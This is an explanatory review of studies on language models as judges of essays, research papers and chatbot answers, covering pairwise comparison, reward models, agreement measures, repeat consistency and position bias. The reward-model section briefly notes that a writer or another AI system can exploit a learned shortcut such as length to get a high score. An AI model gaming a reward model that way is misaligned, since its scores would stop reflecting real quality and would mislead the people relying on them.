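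Comparing every pair soon requires a very large number of comparisons. Thirty essays make 435 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing only some of the pairs and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the results. It cites a study in which counting wins worked almost as well as the model when the judge had compared all pairs, but slightly less well when it had compared only some. In that case an essay can lose often because it was compared with strong essays, and a count of wins ignores that. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 short arguments, or about 22 per argument, and describes versions of the model that allow ties.

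### Is comparing better than marking?

The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced comparative judgment in 1927. *Comparative Judgement* (2023), from the English exam board AQA, reports his argument that people are bad at guessing someone's height but nearly always know which of two people is taller. Comparison also removes the effect of differences in severity, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can agree about which essay is better. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* claims that both people and language models are much better at comparing than at marking, though No More Marking sells comparative assessments.

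In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) of Cambridge Assessment tested whether comparing was what made the difference. They used 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Sixteen examiners had compared random pairs, with an average of 13.4 judgments per essay, and a separate group of 17 had marked every essay in the ordinary way. For each of these comparisons, the researchers looked up the marks that one of the 17 had given the same two essays and treated the essay with the higher mark as the winner.

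The scores built from these artificial comparisons predicted pupils' other English results about as well as the scores from real comparisons. So putting two essays side by side had not improved the examiners' judgment. Comparison scores were better than single ordinary marks, but each one combined more than 13 judgments, using a statistical model that adjusted for examiners' severity. Adjusting the single marks for severity removed almost half of the advantage.

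In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Jones (2025) reanalysed published comparison studies without the statistical model. The results were less reliable or valid in only about a fifth of cases, so the model seems to matter in some studies. The number of judgments matters in all of them, and Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, concluded from 101 sets of comparisons that ten per item are generally enough.

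If comparisons work mainly because each text is judged many times, several quick marks might work as well. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tested this with GCSE examiners. In the simplified method, examiners chose a broad level for each of two criteria, without deciding on an exact mark within it. The last column gives the correlation with pupils' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

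| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Simplified marking | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.74 |

Three simplified marks predicted the other essay as well as ten comparisons did, and took about half the time. The time saving is better supported than the match in prediction, because each method had its own set of 150 essays and the differences between simplified marking and comparison were not statistically significant.

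The Cambridge finding does not transfer directly to AI judges, because a single model does not introduce differences in severity between markers, and running it again does not add a second opinion. But its marks are bunched in a narrow range, and comparison helps with that. In Huang and Zhou's test, GPT-4o-mini also compared each paper with about ten others, and the researchers combined the results with Elo, the chess rating system. This ordered the papers no better than direct marks did (0.41 against 0.42), but it rejected 66.4 percent of the low-scoring papers instead of 4.3 percent. Part of that improvement came from stretching the scores to fill the scale from 1 to 10.

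The researchers then repeated the test on 11,513 submissions and set each method's acceptance line so that it rejected the right share of papers. Direct marks now agreed slightly better than Elo with the reviewers' verdicts and needed about a quarter as many requests to the model. For this model, the advantage of comparison therefore came from where the scores fell relative to the acceptance line, not from ranking the papers better. Both methods still agreed poorly with the reviewers, with direct marks at 0.11 and Elo at 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Setting the line this way also requires knowing roughly how many papers should be rejected.

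Other studies find that comparing texts can rank them better than marking them separately. Wang and colleagues measured 90.5 percent accuracy when GPT-4o chose between two chatbot answers and 88.0 percent when it marked them separately, although smaller models often did better with separate marks. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a study in which GPT-5.4 came closer to lawyers' rankings by comparing answers than by applying a rubric. In another study it cites, on American law exams, comparing answers with the help of a rubric only matched ordinary rubric marking. Comparison is therefore worth trying when a judge's marks bunch together and the user needs a ranking, but it is worth keeping only if it ranks the texts better than averaging as many separate marks as there were comparisons.

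Comparison would still have drawbacks even if it were more accurate. AQA points out that students would find it hard to appeal, because it is difficult to establish why the judges chose as they did, and that quick comparisons may not suit long essays. AQA's other main objection in 2023 was cost, which matters less with an AI judge because it can make thousands of comparisons without taking up examiners' time.

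### Fitting a model to marked texts

Scoring programs fitted to human marks once relied on features such as word length, whereas newer ones use a neural network, which turns the text into a long list of numbers and learns how to convert the list into a mark. In a common form of training, the software adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error:

error = average of (human mark − predicted mark)²

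The output is a mark on the raters' scale. Like the older programs, the model may do badly on a new question. The training also causes score compression, which means that marks cluster near the average. If raters gave half of a group of essays a 2 and the other half a 6, and the model can't distinguish the two halves, predicting 4 for every essay gives the smallest squared error. The less a model can tell good essays from bad ones, the closer its marks stay to the average.

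A cheaper method starts from a language model's marks and uses a small set of human marks to correct them. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) tested this with 25 to 400 human-marked school essays. The best version combined the marks of three language models with the length of the essay. Its agreement with the human marks rose from 0.716 with 25 marked essays to 0.771 with 400.

A formula using length alone scored 0.648 to 0.706, better than both versions that used only the language models' marks. Because a formula can score this well without using the content of the text, a fitted model's high agreement is weak evidence that it measures the quality of the writing.

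### Training a reward model

A reward model learns from pairs of texts in which people preferred one to the other. Developers mostly use it to train chatbots, and the pairs are then two answers to the same request. The network reads each text and gives it a number, r. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the network's numbers in place of the fitted scores:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r of the preferred text − r of the rejected text)))]

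The part in square brackets is the probability that the preferred text wins. If the preferred text scores 2 and the rejected text scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The software averages the loss over all the pairs and adjusts the network to reduce that average. A reward model can score a text it has never seen, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit scores only texts that the judge has compared.

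A reward model's score is meaningful only in comparison with its other scores, because the training loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, so training doesn't favor either pair. A 7 is not a mark out of 10, and it may be a high score from one reward model but a low score from another. If the two texts in each training pair always answer the same request, the scores could also shift by a different amount for each request without changing the loss. It is then unsafe to compare the scores of an essay about school hours and an essay about driverless cars, even if they come from the same reward model.

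A reward model also reflects the preferences of whoever made the choices it was trained on, and a model trained on chatbot answers may have learned little about student essays. Like any fitted model, it can learn a shortcut, such as judging by length, which a writer or another AI system can exploit to get a high score.

### What reasons, examples and panels can repair

Asking the model to give its reasons before the mark has mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that weighted-average scores were more accurate without reasons in 30 of 40 cases. Once a model has written an argument for one view of a text, it puts most of the probability on the mark that fits the argument. With GPT-4o, giving reasons reduced the typical spread of the probabilities from about 10 percent of the scale to 4 percent. Reasons did help some small models choose between two answers. Prometheus-2, for example, was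 right 75 percent of the time with reasons and 33 percent without them.

Newer models can reason before they reply, and the user can set how much. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested several of them in April 2026 using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 with a little, and more reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 0.750 with no reasoning to 0.700 with a little, and recovered only to 0.742 with a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.788 and 0.794 at every setting, so choosing a better model helped more than increasing a weaker model's reasoning.

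Reasons are more useful when they make the model look for particular things. *AutoSCORE* (2025) has a model find the parts of an answer relevant to each rubric item before it gives a mark. On a set of essays, agreement (QWK) rose from 0.251 to 0.344, a clear gain but still low. Reasons can also help a person check the result. The prompt in *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) required a quotation from the applicant's statement for each score, so that a coordinator could check whether the statement supported the score.

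Marked examples show the model what a 2 or a 5 looks like, which should help it place its marks correctly on the scale, but the results depend heavily on which examples the user picks. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) first chose marked essays that resembled the new one, and the model's marks drifted towards those of the latest examples. A fixed set of one excellent, one average and one failed essay worked better. Huang and Zhou also showed GPT-4o-mini the three most similar papers with their scores, and 94 percent of its ratings still fell between 6 and 8. Those three scores averaged close to the middle for nearly every paper, so they gave the model little information about the ends of the scale.

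A panel of several models can average out mistakes that its members make independently, but different models often make the same mistakes. If n judges are equally good and their errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and put their combined worth at 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. By the formula, a correlation of 0.39 is enough to reduce nine judges to about 2.2, and with that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. The figure for essays may differ, since the test did not involve judging writing.

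A panel can also do worse than its best member. When Liu and colleagues combined six small models with equal weights, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.304, compared with 0.341 for the best single model on each task. A method that learned how much weight to give each model for each text reached 0.383, although its lead over the best single model could be due to chance. After the team added six more test conditions, the learned method was ahead in 12 of 16, by an average of 0.04. This method still needs texts rated by humans to learn the weights.

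Weighting the judges on a panel differently cannot add a view that none of them holds. *SoK* describes a study of Thai bar exam answers that the grading rules did not cover and on which three human examiners had disagreed. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave marks at or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

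## How to measure agreement and consistency

Researchers have several measures of how closely an AI judge's marks match people's marks, and the same judge can look excellent by one measure and useless by another. They also measure consistency, which is whether the judge gives the same verdict when they rerun it, reword the prompt or swap the order of two texts.

### Counting matching marks

The simplest measure is exact agreement:

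exact agreement = number of texts with identical marks / number of texts

Agreement within one mark also counts near misses, such as a 4 where the teacher gave a 5. A high rate of such agreement is easy to achieve on a short scale. A judge that gives every essay a 3 is within one mark whenever the teacher gave a 2, 3 or 4.

Neither measure shows whether the judge is generous or harsh. For that, researchers use the average difference:

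average difference = sum of (AI mark − human mark) / number of texts

A result of +0.5 means the AI's marks are half a mark too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a judge that marks half the essays two marks too high and the other half two marks too low has an average difference of zero. Averaging the errors without their signs gives their typical size, which in this example is two marks.

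### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose teachers pass 90 of 100 essays and an AI judge passes all 100. Exact agreement is 90 percent, although the AI hasn't identified a single failing essay. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two markers would agree if each gave out the same proportions of marks at random. It is calculated by multiplying the two markers' shares for each mark and adding up the results. The teachers pass 0.9 of the essays and the AI passes all of them, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, which means the agreement is no better than chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means agreement worse than chance.

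Now suppose a different AI fails ten essays, five of which the teachers also failed. It also agrees with the teachers on 90 essays, but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.44. Raw agreement becomes less informative as the marks become more lopsided. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use the same one of two labels 95 percent of the time. They would agree on 90.5 percent of texts by chance, so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

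Kappa depends on the mix of texts as well as on the judge. A judge that correctly classifies 90 percent of passing essays and 90 percent of failing ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the essays deserve to pass, but only 0.59 if nine in ten do. Kappas from two different collections of essays are therefore hard to compare.

### Large errors and rank order

Ordinary kappa treats every wrong mark alike, so giving a 5 to an essay that deserved a 6 counts as heavily as giving it a 1. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the errors, so an error of one mark counts as 1, an error of two as 4 and an error of three as 9:

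QWK = 1 − (average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every human mark with every AI mark, instead of pairing only the two marks for the same essay.

Rank correlation ignores the marks themselves and compares the order of the texts. Spearman's version, for texts without ties, is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

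where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. Suppose a teacher ranks five essays A, B, C, D, E and an AI ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four essays are one place out, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Tied texts share the average of their places, and the software then calculates an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

The table below applies all these measures to invented marks. A teacher marked ten essays from 1 to 5, and three AI judges marked the same essays in the same order.

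| | Marks | Exact agreement | Within one mark | Average difference | Kappa | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 2 3 3 3 3 3 3 4 4 | | | | | | |
| Flat judge | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 60% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Generous judge | 3 3 4 4 4 4 4 4 5 5 | 0% | 100% | +1.0 | −0.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Uneven judge | 1 2 3 2 3 4 3 4 4 5 | 50% | 100% | +0.1 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

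The flat judge has the highest exact agreement and an average error of zero, but its marks don't show which essays are better. The generous judge's marks are all exactly 1 higher than the teacher's, so it never agrees exactly, but subtracting 1 corrects every mark. Agreement within one mark is the same for all three judges.

Some AI reviewers give nearly every paper the same score. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), twenty models reviewed submissions to the ICLR 2027 conference in November 2026, using the conference's four-point scale. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. Human reviewers gave a 2 in 56 percent of their reviews of those papers and a 4 in 3 percent. A reviewer that gave every paper a 2 would therefore have matched 56 percent of the human ratings exactly and come within one point of 97 percent.

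Guo also asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions, and these estimates were more informative than the ratings. In a set of papers from the previous year's conference, the two GPT models' ratings separated accepted papers from rejected ones no better than chance. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher estimated percentile 66 percent of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 72 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

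The choice of pass line can also make the measures diverge. In Huang and Zhou's test, GPT-4o-mini rated nearly every paper 6 or higher. One set of its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.396 with the reviewers' scores but a kappa of only 0.046 when a 6 counted as acceptance. Moving the line to reject about the right share of papers raised kappa to 0.288. Averaging five runs raised the rank correlation to 0.482 but left kappa at the original line unchanged. A teacher who wants to use an AI's marks as grades therefore needs to check the average difference and QWK, while an editor deciding which papers to read first should look mainly at rank correlation.

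### Twenty-one judges on chatbot answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa using about 541,000 judgments that they collected from 21 models in March and April 2026. One of their three test collections was MT-Bench, in which people had compared pairs of answers and chosen the better one or declared a tie. Chatbots wrote all the answers, so the results are not evidence about judging human writing.

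On MT-Bench, the models' raw agreement with people was 79 to 85 percent, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points across the models. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. But if chance agreement were one third, 85 percent raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above any kappa they found.

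Ties probably explain much of the rest. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so picking a winner in those cases lowers a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement. Results on RewardBench, which has only two possible verdicts, support this reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6 percent of the RewardBench labels. With a chance level of one half, that implies a kappa of 0.91, and the researchers measured 0.90.

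Interpreting a kappa near 0.5 also requires knowing how well people agree with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that in MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human ratings, people agreed 82.7 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters, was only 0.478. The subset and the formula differ slightly from those of Norman and colleagues, but the best AI judges appear to agree with people on this task about as well as people agree with each other.

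Judges that ranked high on one benchmark did not always rank high on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one. A model that is good at predicting which answer people will like may be poor at identifying which answer is correct.

### Asking the same judge again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two AI-written answers to each of 29 questions. Each model judged every pair 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. Verdicts on most questions varied less, with medians of 4 and 6 percent for the two models, but for 8 of the 29 questions the figure was above 20 percent. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so these judges would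 probably be more consistent when one text is clearly better.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more consistent. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for a majority of three runs and 95 percent for a majority of eleven. Close pairs need many more votes. If a judge picks essay A in 70 percent of its runs, a majority of eleven runs will pick A 92 percent of the time, but if it picks A in only 55 percent, that figure falls to 63 percent. For such a close pair, reporting a near tie is more informative than adding more runs.

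Most of the variation comes from randomness in how the model chooses words, which users can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most likely word each time. This cut the share of minority verdicts to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan thinks the remaining variation comes from the provider's computations, such as small rounding differences.

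Switching off the randomness does not make the verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three openly available models check AI-written summaries for factual errors. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, averaged 79.4 percent accuracy in single runs and scored 79.2 percent with the randomness switched off. A majority vote over three runs reached 80.6 percent. The other two models showed the same pattern, so voting is the better choice if a user can run the model three times.

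Newer AI models differ in how consistently they score the same research paper. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that Zongrui Yang and a team at the University of Auckland collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with each model reviewing every paper ten times. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving the same score in all ten runs for 56.5 percent of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30 percent.

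Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test, which makes 56.5 percent a less serious failure than Voss suggests. A judge that gave each paper its usual score 94 percent of the time would give ten identical scores to only about 54 percent of papers. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5 to 100 percent of papers. That is steady enough to separate strong papers from weak ones, though a paper near the acceptance line could still be accepted in one run and rejected in the next.

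Other studies from autumn 2026 show how much consistency depends on the model. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review ten ICLR papers ten times each. The typical spread was about 0.5 rating points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared two reviews of each paper from each of six AI reviewers. The two most consistent reviewers changed their rating in only 5 and 6 percent of cases.

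A judge can look consistent because its marks fall within a narrow range, as happened in Chiang and Lee's experiment. Jev, one of the two steady reviewers, rated 99 percent of the papers "weak accept" or higher, though ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4 percent of submissions. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, found that GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5 percent of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on the stricter pass marks because it failed every submission. Opus was slightly more consistent on individual rubric items, but when its judgments changed, they more often involved items that decided whether a submission passed.

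The intraclass correlation avoids this problem because it estimates a judge's reliability on the same 0-to-1 scale used for human raters. In Huang and Zhou's test, GPT-4o-mini had an intraclass correlation of only 0.417, meaning that more than half of the variation in its ratings was noise. Its repeated ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points on average, but its ratings of different papers hardly varied either.

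### Changing the prompt or the version

An exact repeat doesn't show whether rewording the instructions would change the verdict. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and tried both on ten questions with each of two models. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller changes to prompts, such as typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They estimated how much these changes altered the quality that each mark stood for, and treated a variation of less than 10 percent as acceptable. When GPT-4o marked news summaries, the variation was within this limit for relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but reached 29 percent for coherence. Each trait a judge marks may therefore need a separate check.

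Replacing a model with a newer version can change the marks far more than rerunning the same version. In Guo's study, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave one of the two accepting scores to 82 percent of the papers in the main sample. Opus 5.5, released in September, gave those scores to 12 percent, while human reviewers gave them in 31 percent of their reviews. Rerunning either version moved only one paper across the acceptance threshold. The two versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers, but a conference that had set its threshold using the older version would have to set it again.

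### Swapping the order of two texts

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a text because it came first or second. To test for it, a researcher shows the judge essays A and B, then B and A. An unbiased judge should pick the same essay both times. If the judge picks A the first time and B the second, it has picked whichever essay came first.

An ordinary repeat test misses position bias. A judge that always picked the first essay would score perfectly for consistency as long as nobody changed the order. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in two models. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat score, 0.992 where 1 is perfect, and also the strongest position bias. They measure the bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half, so Qwen's 0.192 means that the first answer won either about 69 or about 31 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had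 a repeat score of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower repeat score (0.958) but almost no position bias (0.004).

The overall win rate can understate the effect of text order, because a judge may favour the first text in some pairs and the second in others. Norman and colleagues also counted how often the verdict changed when the two texts were swapped. Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, but 18.1 percent of its verdicts changed. Some of those changes were variation between runs, since this model also had one of the lowest repeat scores.

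Swaps changed more verdicts on the harder JudgeBench questions, an average of 17 percent compared with 10 percent on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, only about 2 percent. The tests were run at a temperature of zero, with reasoning switched off or limited for models that reason before replying, so the same models could behave differently in normal use.

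Researchers can mistake another preference for position bias. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan counts as position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer labelled A, so it may partly have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

Researchers who ask an AI judge to compare two texts in both orders can count a win only if the same text wins twice, and a tie otherwise. Choosing one order at random takes half as many judgments and, over many comparisons, stops the order bias from favouring any group of texts. The bias can still affect an individual result, such as a single comparison that decides a prize.

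### Why agreement between AI judges proves little

Shared mistakes also make unanimous verdicts from AI judges less reliable, even though the judges agree more often. Suppose three judges each pick the better of two essays 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three pick the better essay in 51.2 percent of cases and the worse one in 0.8 percent, so they are unanimous in 52 percent of cases and right in 98.5 percent of those. If they always make the same errors, they are unanimous every time but right only 80 percent of the time.

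AI judges may share errors because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) reports a test of eight models from different families on 1,404 past submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers'.

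The comparison with human reviewers matters because it is easy to overstate how correlated the AIs' errors are. Researchers usually calculate an AI's error by subtracting a human mark from the AI's mark. If the human mark is too low, every AI's mark looks too high, so their errors appear correlated even if the AIs have nothing in common.

The models also overlooked some of the same faults. Even pooled, the eight reviews missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, although this count leaves out real faults that only the models noticed. AI reviewers can still differ widely in severity. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) found that four models, given the same 200 published articles, recommended major revision or rejection for between 17.5 and 100 percent of them.

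After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). In another part of the study, nine AI systems acted as the person who makes the final decision on a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read human reviews. Part of that gap is expected, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews. The conference was also not always right when the nine systems disagreed with it, since a second human committee would often have decided differently too.

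Mueller's team tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and discouraging the models from conforming. No remedy both made the models' judgments independent again and improved the panel's scores.

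## Student essays: how closely AI marks match teachers' marks

Most published figures for agreement between language models and human raters on student essays lie between 0.30 and 0.80, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This range comes from Li and colleagues' synthesis of 65 studies up to August 2025. It mixes quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones, with ordinary and rank correlations. It excludes very low and very high values; the lowest kappa was −0.10 and the highest was 0.97.

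### Why the 65 studies disagree

Some of the variation in agreement comes from the prompt. In one study, Bard and ChatGPT marked student work using a prompt that described the rubric, with kappas of −0.10 and 0.14. Adding example essays, arranged from low to high scores, raised the kappas to 0.32 and 0.53.

Agreement also depends on the task. The lowest correlation in the synthesis, 0.17, was for GPT-3.5's marks for mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) in essays by learners of English. The highest, 0.91, was for GPT-4 on physics essays, where the rubric was detailed and the researchers averaged several runs. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, and agreement tended to be higher on well-known public collections than on small sets of classroom essays. Raters of public collections often have special training, which makes their marks more consistent and so easier to match. The models'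 training text may also have included some of the public essays.

Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because the studies' figures aren't comparable. Some studies published only their best result, while others published an average over many prompts. Many also gave too little evidence of how reliable the human marks were, so a kappa of 0.5 could mean a weak model or inconsistent human raters.

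The studies also cover some models and types of writing far more than others. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, compared with five for Claude and three for Gemini. Fifty-five studies used writing from language classes, and only seven used essays that tested subject knowledge. A history teacher choosing a model in late 2026 can learn from the synthesis that results vary widely, but can't learn much about what to expect from that model.

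### Psychology essays at three universities

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, covers newer models and a subject in which knowledge counts towards the mark. The researchers collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. The essays came from 87 assignments, and each had an official mark from 0 to 100 that had gone through the university's usual checks.

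Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same essays. The team tried 27 prompts with each model, varying how much of the rubric the prompt included, whether it described the usual spread of marks, and whether the model marked the essay as a whole, criterion by criterion, or by choosing a degree band first. The team used 153 of the essays to pick the best prompt for each model and set each model's weight in a combined mark. The table compares the combined marks with the official ones.

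| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

If anything, these results slightly overstate the AI's agreement with the official marks, because they include the 153 essays used for tuning. Manchester Metropolitan supplied 60 percent of the essays, so overall the AI matched the official band only about 44 percent of the time.

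Putting an essay in the right degree band is difficult because a band can be only ten marks wide. British universities usually award a first from 70 marks, an upper second from 60 and a lower second from 50. If official marks are spread evenly within a ten-mark band, an error of five marks puts an essay in the wrong band half the time. An average error of 5.2 marks is therefore enough to make the band unreliable, and the band is what students and employers look at.

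At Cambridge, the QWK of 0.61 was close to the level expected between two human markers. OpRaise based that expectation on typical agreement across British universities, which is a looser benchmark than a second marking of the same essays. Agreement at the other two universities was below the expected level. The researchers suggest that the assignments, courses or students may explain the differences, but they can't say which. Testing the system only at Cambridge would have led to a large overestimate of its performance at Manchester Metropolitan.

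Random variation in the AI's marks did not cause the disagreement. When each model marked 100 of the essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99 percent of the time, Claude 98 percent and GPT-5.4 84 percent. Reliability (intraclass correlation) was 0.97 or higher for all three. The models also agreed with one another, with a QWK above 0.74 for every pair, more closely than their combined mark agreed with the examiners at any of the three universities. Even so, all three models chose the same degree band for only 56 percent of essays.

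The models all gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more linking words. The examiners' marks were almost unrelated to these features. Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of the combined AI mark, mostly because of Gemini and Claude, though its effect was only small to medium. These are associations across different essays, so they don't show that padding an essay would raise its mark.

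### Middling marks for the best and worst essays

All three models also gave marks closer to the middle of the range than the examiners did. On average, each model gave several marks less to an essay that examiners had marked 75, and several marks more to one they had marked 50. Claude's marks at Nottingham had 82 percent of the spread of the human marks, while Gemini's at Cambridge had 47 percent. Warning the models about this in some of the prompts did not eliminate the problem, and neither did combining the three models. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, said in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) that relying on the models would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance".

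Some of that gap would appear even with a perfect judge. The essays with the highest official marks include a few whose examiner was too generous, and a perfect judge would mark those lower. If the official marks have a reliability of 0.6, a perfect judge's marks would have 77 percent (the square root of 0.6) of their spread. Examiners' errors could therefore explain Claude's 82 percent, but Gemini's 47 percent is far too narrow for that.

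Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found much stronger compression. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, chosen to cover a wide range of human marks, on seven criteria. They pooled the results from both models and four ways of prompting them. Their statistical analysis predicted that the AI would add about 16 marks to an essay that humans gave 50 and take about 13 from one they gave 80, leaving both at 66 or 67. With a reliability of 0.6 for the human marks, a perfect judge would on average have given these essays about 56 and 74, so most of the convergence came from the models.

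A department that checked only the class average could miss this. Under most prompts, the AI average was within about five marks of the human average of 66.1, but individual AI marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. A formula can stretch compressed marks back to the normal range, but that doesn't help much if the model has barely separated the strong essays from the weak ones.

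### Seventy thousand pieces of school writing

No More Marking, a company that sells AI-assisted writing assessments and has worked with more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales, reports very different results. It first asked language models for marks. According to its paper *Can you find the AI howler?*, the model often agreed with the average mark from a large group of teachers, but it disagreed in a significant minority of cases, and some of those decisions were baffling. The company then switched to pairwise comparison and combined thousands of the AI's choices into scores.

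No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14 at 177 British secondary schools. Most of the schools had the AI make 90 percent of the comparisons between pieces. Teachers made 133,983 comparisons, and the AI agreed with 83 percent of them. The company counts an agreement when the piece the teacher chose also has the higher AI score. In four earlier projects, agreement was between 80 and 85 percent.

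The remaining 22,913 disagreements were mostly small. In half of them, the AI scores of the two pieces were no more than 15 points apart on the company's scale, which runs from about 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of about 40. Only 324 disagreements, or 0.24 percent of the teachers' decisions, involved a gap of more than 80 points.

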